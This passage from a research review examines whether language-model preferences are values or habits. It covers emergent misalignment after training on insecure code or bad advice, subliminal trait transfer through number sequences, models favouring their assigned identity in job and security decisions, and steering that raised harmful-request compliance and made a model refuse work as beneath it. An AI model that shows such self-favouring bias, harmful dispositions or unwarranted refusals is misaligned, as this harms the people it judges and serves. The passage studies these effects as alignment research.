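Jan Betley and colleagues also discovered emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. They first found it in a model trained to write insecure code, and their original test had only eight open-ended questions. Such questions are suitable for detecting misalignment because they allow many harmless answers and don't force the model to give a harmful one. However, they don't test choices among equally valid outputs, since a harmful answer is not acceptable.

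The effect of harmful training varies widely between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before that training to partly predict which questions would bring out misaligned answers afterward.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on a larger scale with 822 real user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. They trained six models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, in 12 combinations. Before training, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training examples. After training, GPT-5.4 scored how evil each answer was.

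The models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The correlation was −0.07 in the same models without the harmful training. The researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the relationship is probably weaker for a single prompt.

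The researchers also checked whether open-ended prompts just give a bad disposition more room to show. For the three kinds of bad advice, more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training examples, so the effects of open-endedness and similarity are hard to separate. For insecure code, they found no strong link between the two, yet distance from the training examples still predicted harm, so open-endedness alone can't explain the pattern.

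The form of the training data mattered too. Examples written as code produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than examples with the same content written as requests for advice. The internal changes also differed between datasets. In one model, the direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice was similar to the one for bad financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04).

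Li and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't simply switch the model to an evil persona. This is evidence for a habit rather than a value, because a general principle of harming people shouldn't depend so much on whether the training examples looked like code. But a narrow habit of writing insecure code wouldn't explain harmful advice on other subjects. The disposition seems to spread to questions that the model represents as similar to its training examples, so it can look like a value to someone who asks only such questions.

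### A trait hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model picks up a trait by training on outputs that appear unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes replies that contain anything except numbers and separators. A "student", which is the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining replies and then answers questions about its favourite animal.

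A student model trained on the teacher's numbers often names the teacher's favourite animal, although the numbers contain no words about animals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) uses control numbers, which the same model produced without any instruction or other intervention to favour an animal, to confirm that training on numbers isn't enough by itself to cause this effect.

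Nief and colleagues trained each student model on 10,000 replies, then asked 50 questions 100 times each. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, even when the prompt had nothing to do with animals. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves after being trained, with rank-32 adapters, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The rate before training was 8.9%.

| System prompt during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
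|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 95.7% |

It is hard to call a disposition a value if it nearly disappears when the system prompt names another company's model. The effect also depends on the training method. It was weak when the LoRA adapter's rank was too low or too high, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the model's weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect is usually absent with full training, but that penalties limiting how far the model changes can restore it, so LoRA is not the only way to produce it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the prompted version worked in only one of four models and failed for a more complex message, that AI is superior to humans.

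Even so, the experiment shows that apparently arbitrary outputs can carry information about a trait. The instruction to love wolves slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for certain numbers, and training makes the student imitate those changes. One proposed explanation is that some number and animal tokens are linked inside the model, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. The information can be concentrated in a few tokens. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per sequence accounted for an average of 67% of the total difference in likelihood between owl-loving and neutral prompts.

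A person couldn't read the trait from these numbers. If the trait raised the frequency of one digit from 10% to 11%, seeing that digit would multiply the odds in favour of the trait by only 1.1, and seeing any other digit would lower them by about 1%. Over 10,000 independent digits from a model with the trait, the combined evidence would typically favour the trait by about 220 to 1. But calculating this requires knowing both frequencies in advance, which means having the same model with and without the trait.

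A model's preference for 17 could therefore contain information about its other dispositions even if no one could interpret it. Those dispositions also wouldn't necessarily be reasons for choosing 17, since a love of wolves, for example, doesn't make one number better than another.

### A preference for its own name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed a model's apparent identity instead of its training. They gave models a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. The task has no correct answer. The table shows how often GPT-4o favoured GPT, either by pairing GPT with a good word or by pairing its rival with a bad one.

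| Setting | GPT or Gemini | GPT or Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98% | 90% |
| Developer interface, no identity given | 53% | 51% |
| Told that it is ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| Told that it is the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The preference disappeared in the developer interface, where no system prompt identified the model. It returned when the researchers told the model its own name, and reversed when they gave it the rival's name instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference also changed with its assigned identity, although it had no clear preference between the two names when told it was ChatGPT.

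The reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 0.46 between calls, close to the maximum of 0.5. In most calls, GPT-4o must have given nearly all the good words to one name and nearly all the bad ones to the other. The rates near 50% must then come from the favoured name varying between calls, rather than from an even split within each call. The identity prompt determined which name the model favoured. The percentages therefore resemble repeated choices between two names more than many separate judgments about words, so they are a poor measure of how strong the preference is.

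Several controls test simpler explanations for this preference. Telling the model "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the same preference for GPT, so mentioning the name isn't enough to cause it. Models told that they were Kingo, an invented model, also favoured Kingo and its invented maker, which they can't have learned from text about Kingo. Instructions to be neutral barely reduced the preference.

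Lehr and colleagues argue that this makes mere role-playing unlikely, but a model could follow the instruction to be ChatGPT more closely than the instruction to be neutral. A company's assistant usually speaks well of the company's products, and a model may have learned to write like such an assistant.

The preference also affected decisions with more at stake. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 out of 7 to a job applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. Models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests involving job applicants, security software and medical chatbots.

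A single principle, favouring whatever is linked to "me", predicts all these results, so it fits the definition of a value used here better than a favourite number does. But who "me" refers to depends on the prompt. The preference changed when the name changed, so it isn't a fixed loyalty to the company that made the model.

### A direction for liking a task

Other researchers have looked for preferences inside the model. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a report on an early stage of the work, Gemma 3 (27B) chose between pairs drawn from 10,000 tasks and began the one it chose. The tasks included real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility to each task with Thurstone's model, then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the utility from the model's activations as it reads one task on its own:

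predicted utility = w·x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each and b is a constant. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.86.

A probe could predict the model's preferences well by recognising mathematics, which the model tends to choose, and harmful requests, which it avoids. To check this, the researchers left one topic at a time out of the probe's training and tested the probe on that topic. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's preferences, compared with 0.35 for a probe that used a separate program's summary of the text. A probe on the base model reached 0.63, so much of the information that predicts the preferences is present before assistant training, although the base model may not use it to choose.

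In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 6,000 tasks and a second model, Qwen 3.5 (122B), for which the correlation was 0.94. To test whether the probe also tracks changes in preference, they told a model in its prompt that it adored or hated cheese. The change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the model's choices.

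A more demanding test used an evil persona. On Gemma, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones under the normal assistant persona, but 1.15 points below them under the evil persona. A probe based only on the text still scored the harmless tasks higher. On Qwen, the gap shrank but didn't reverse. The assistant's probe also predicted the evil persona's task utilities, though only weakly (a correlation of 0.24). The two personas' utilities correlated at −0.15, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have correlated negatively with the evil persona's utilities.

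The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. In the early report, this changed Gemma's choices by only about 17 percentage points on borderline pairs. When Gilg and colleagues steered an earlier layer more strongly, the rate at which Gemma chose a task moved from about 1% to 99%, even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction of the same size had no effect. None of the methods they tried had a similar effect on Qwen.

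For Gemma, one direction predicts and changes choices across many subjects, which is better evidence of a general preference than any list of choices. But the direction may represent something broader than preference. Steering all of the text towards higher utility raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and in open-ended conversation it made the model turn down some work as beneath it. The direction also follows the current persona, so it may show what that character likes without showing that the model has the same values in every role.

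Many of the pairs were also far from equal, since a safety-trained model has an obvious reason to avoid a harmful request. The next step for choices among equals would be to test whether the direction predicts choices between activities with the same welfare rating, or between names that differ only in their place in the list. If it predicted the first but not the second, it would help separate preferences from position habits.

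### Turning 17 into 15

Huang and Liu made a much smaller change, raising a single activation in Qwen3-4B from −9.86 to −8.04 just before the model answered "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." The model's answer changed from 17 to 15, as the probability of 17 fell from 59.6% to 49.2% and that of 15 rose from 40.4% to 50.7%.

Both answers begin with 1, and the researchers removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The edit still affected the second digit because a model stores intermediate results for earlier text and uses them as it writes. When the researchers restored some of these stored results to their unedited state, the answer returned to 17. The first digit can therefore be the same even when the stored results differ in a way that determines the rest of the answer.

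They picked this prompt because it was the only case among 199 measured conditions in which an edit changed the most likely number. Before the edit, the odds of 17 over 15 were only about 1.5 to 1, compared with hundreds of millions to one for a typical prompt among the 18 they studied. On a new wording, a slightly larger edit lowered the odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit from about 56,000 to 1 to 39,000 to 1, but the answer stayed at 17. The activation influenced the odds in both cases, but it could decide the answer only when the model was already close to a tie.

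Turning off the same neuron had a larger effect when the range was 1 to 40, raising the share of 17 among sampled replies from 2% to 77% on new wordings. This doesn't show that the neuron causes the model's natural preferences, because setting it to the value it had under a request for equally likely numbers moved the model's answers only about 1% of the way towards those it gives to that request. In a similar test, replacing all the activations at that point in the layer moved the answers 42% of the way.

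An edit can therefore control a choice without explaining how the model normally makes it. This may also be true of edits to Gemma's preference direction, although its scores also follow natural differences between tasks and personas. Causal control doesn't distinguish a value from a habit either, since researchers can steer a preference for the number 17 as well as one for harmless work. The evidence for a value is stronger the more kinds of choices the same internal feature helps explain, but Huang and Liu's neuron has so far been tested mainly on numbers.

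They don't show where the preference for 17 comes from, and comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models don't show which training examples are responsible. To find out, researchers could take a model with public training data, replace the number 17 in its tuning examples with other numbers, and train it again from the same base model. If the new model no longer favoured 17, those examples would be a cause of the preference. If it still did, the preference might come from pretraining or from examples that never mention the number, since subliminal learning shows that a model can pick up a preference from such examples.
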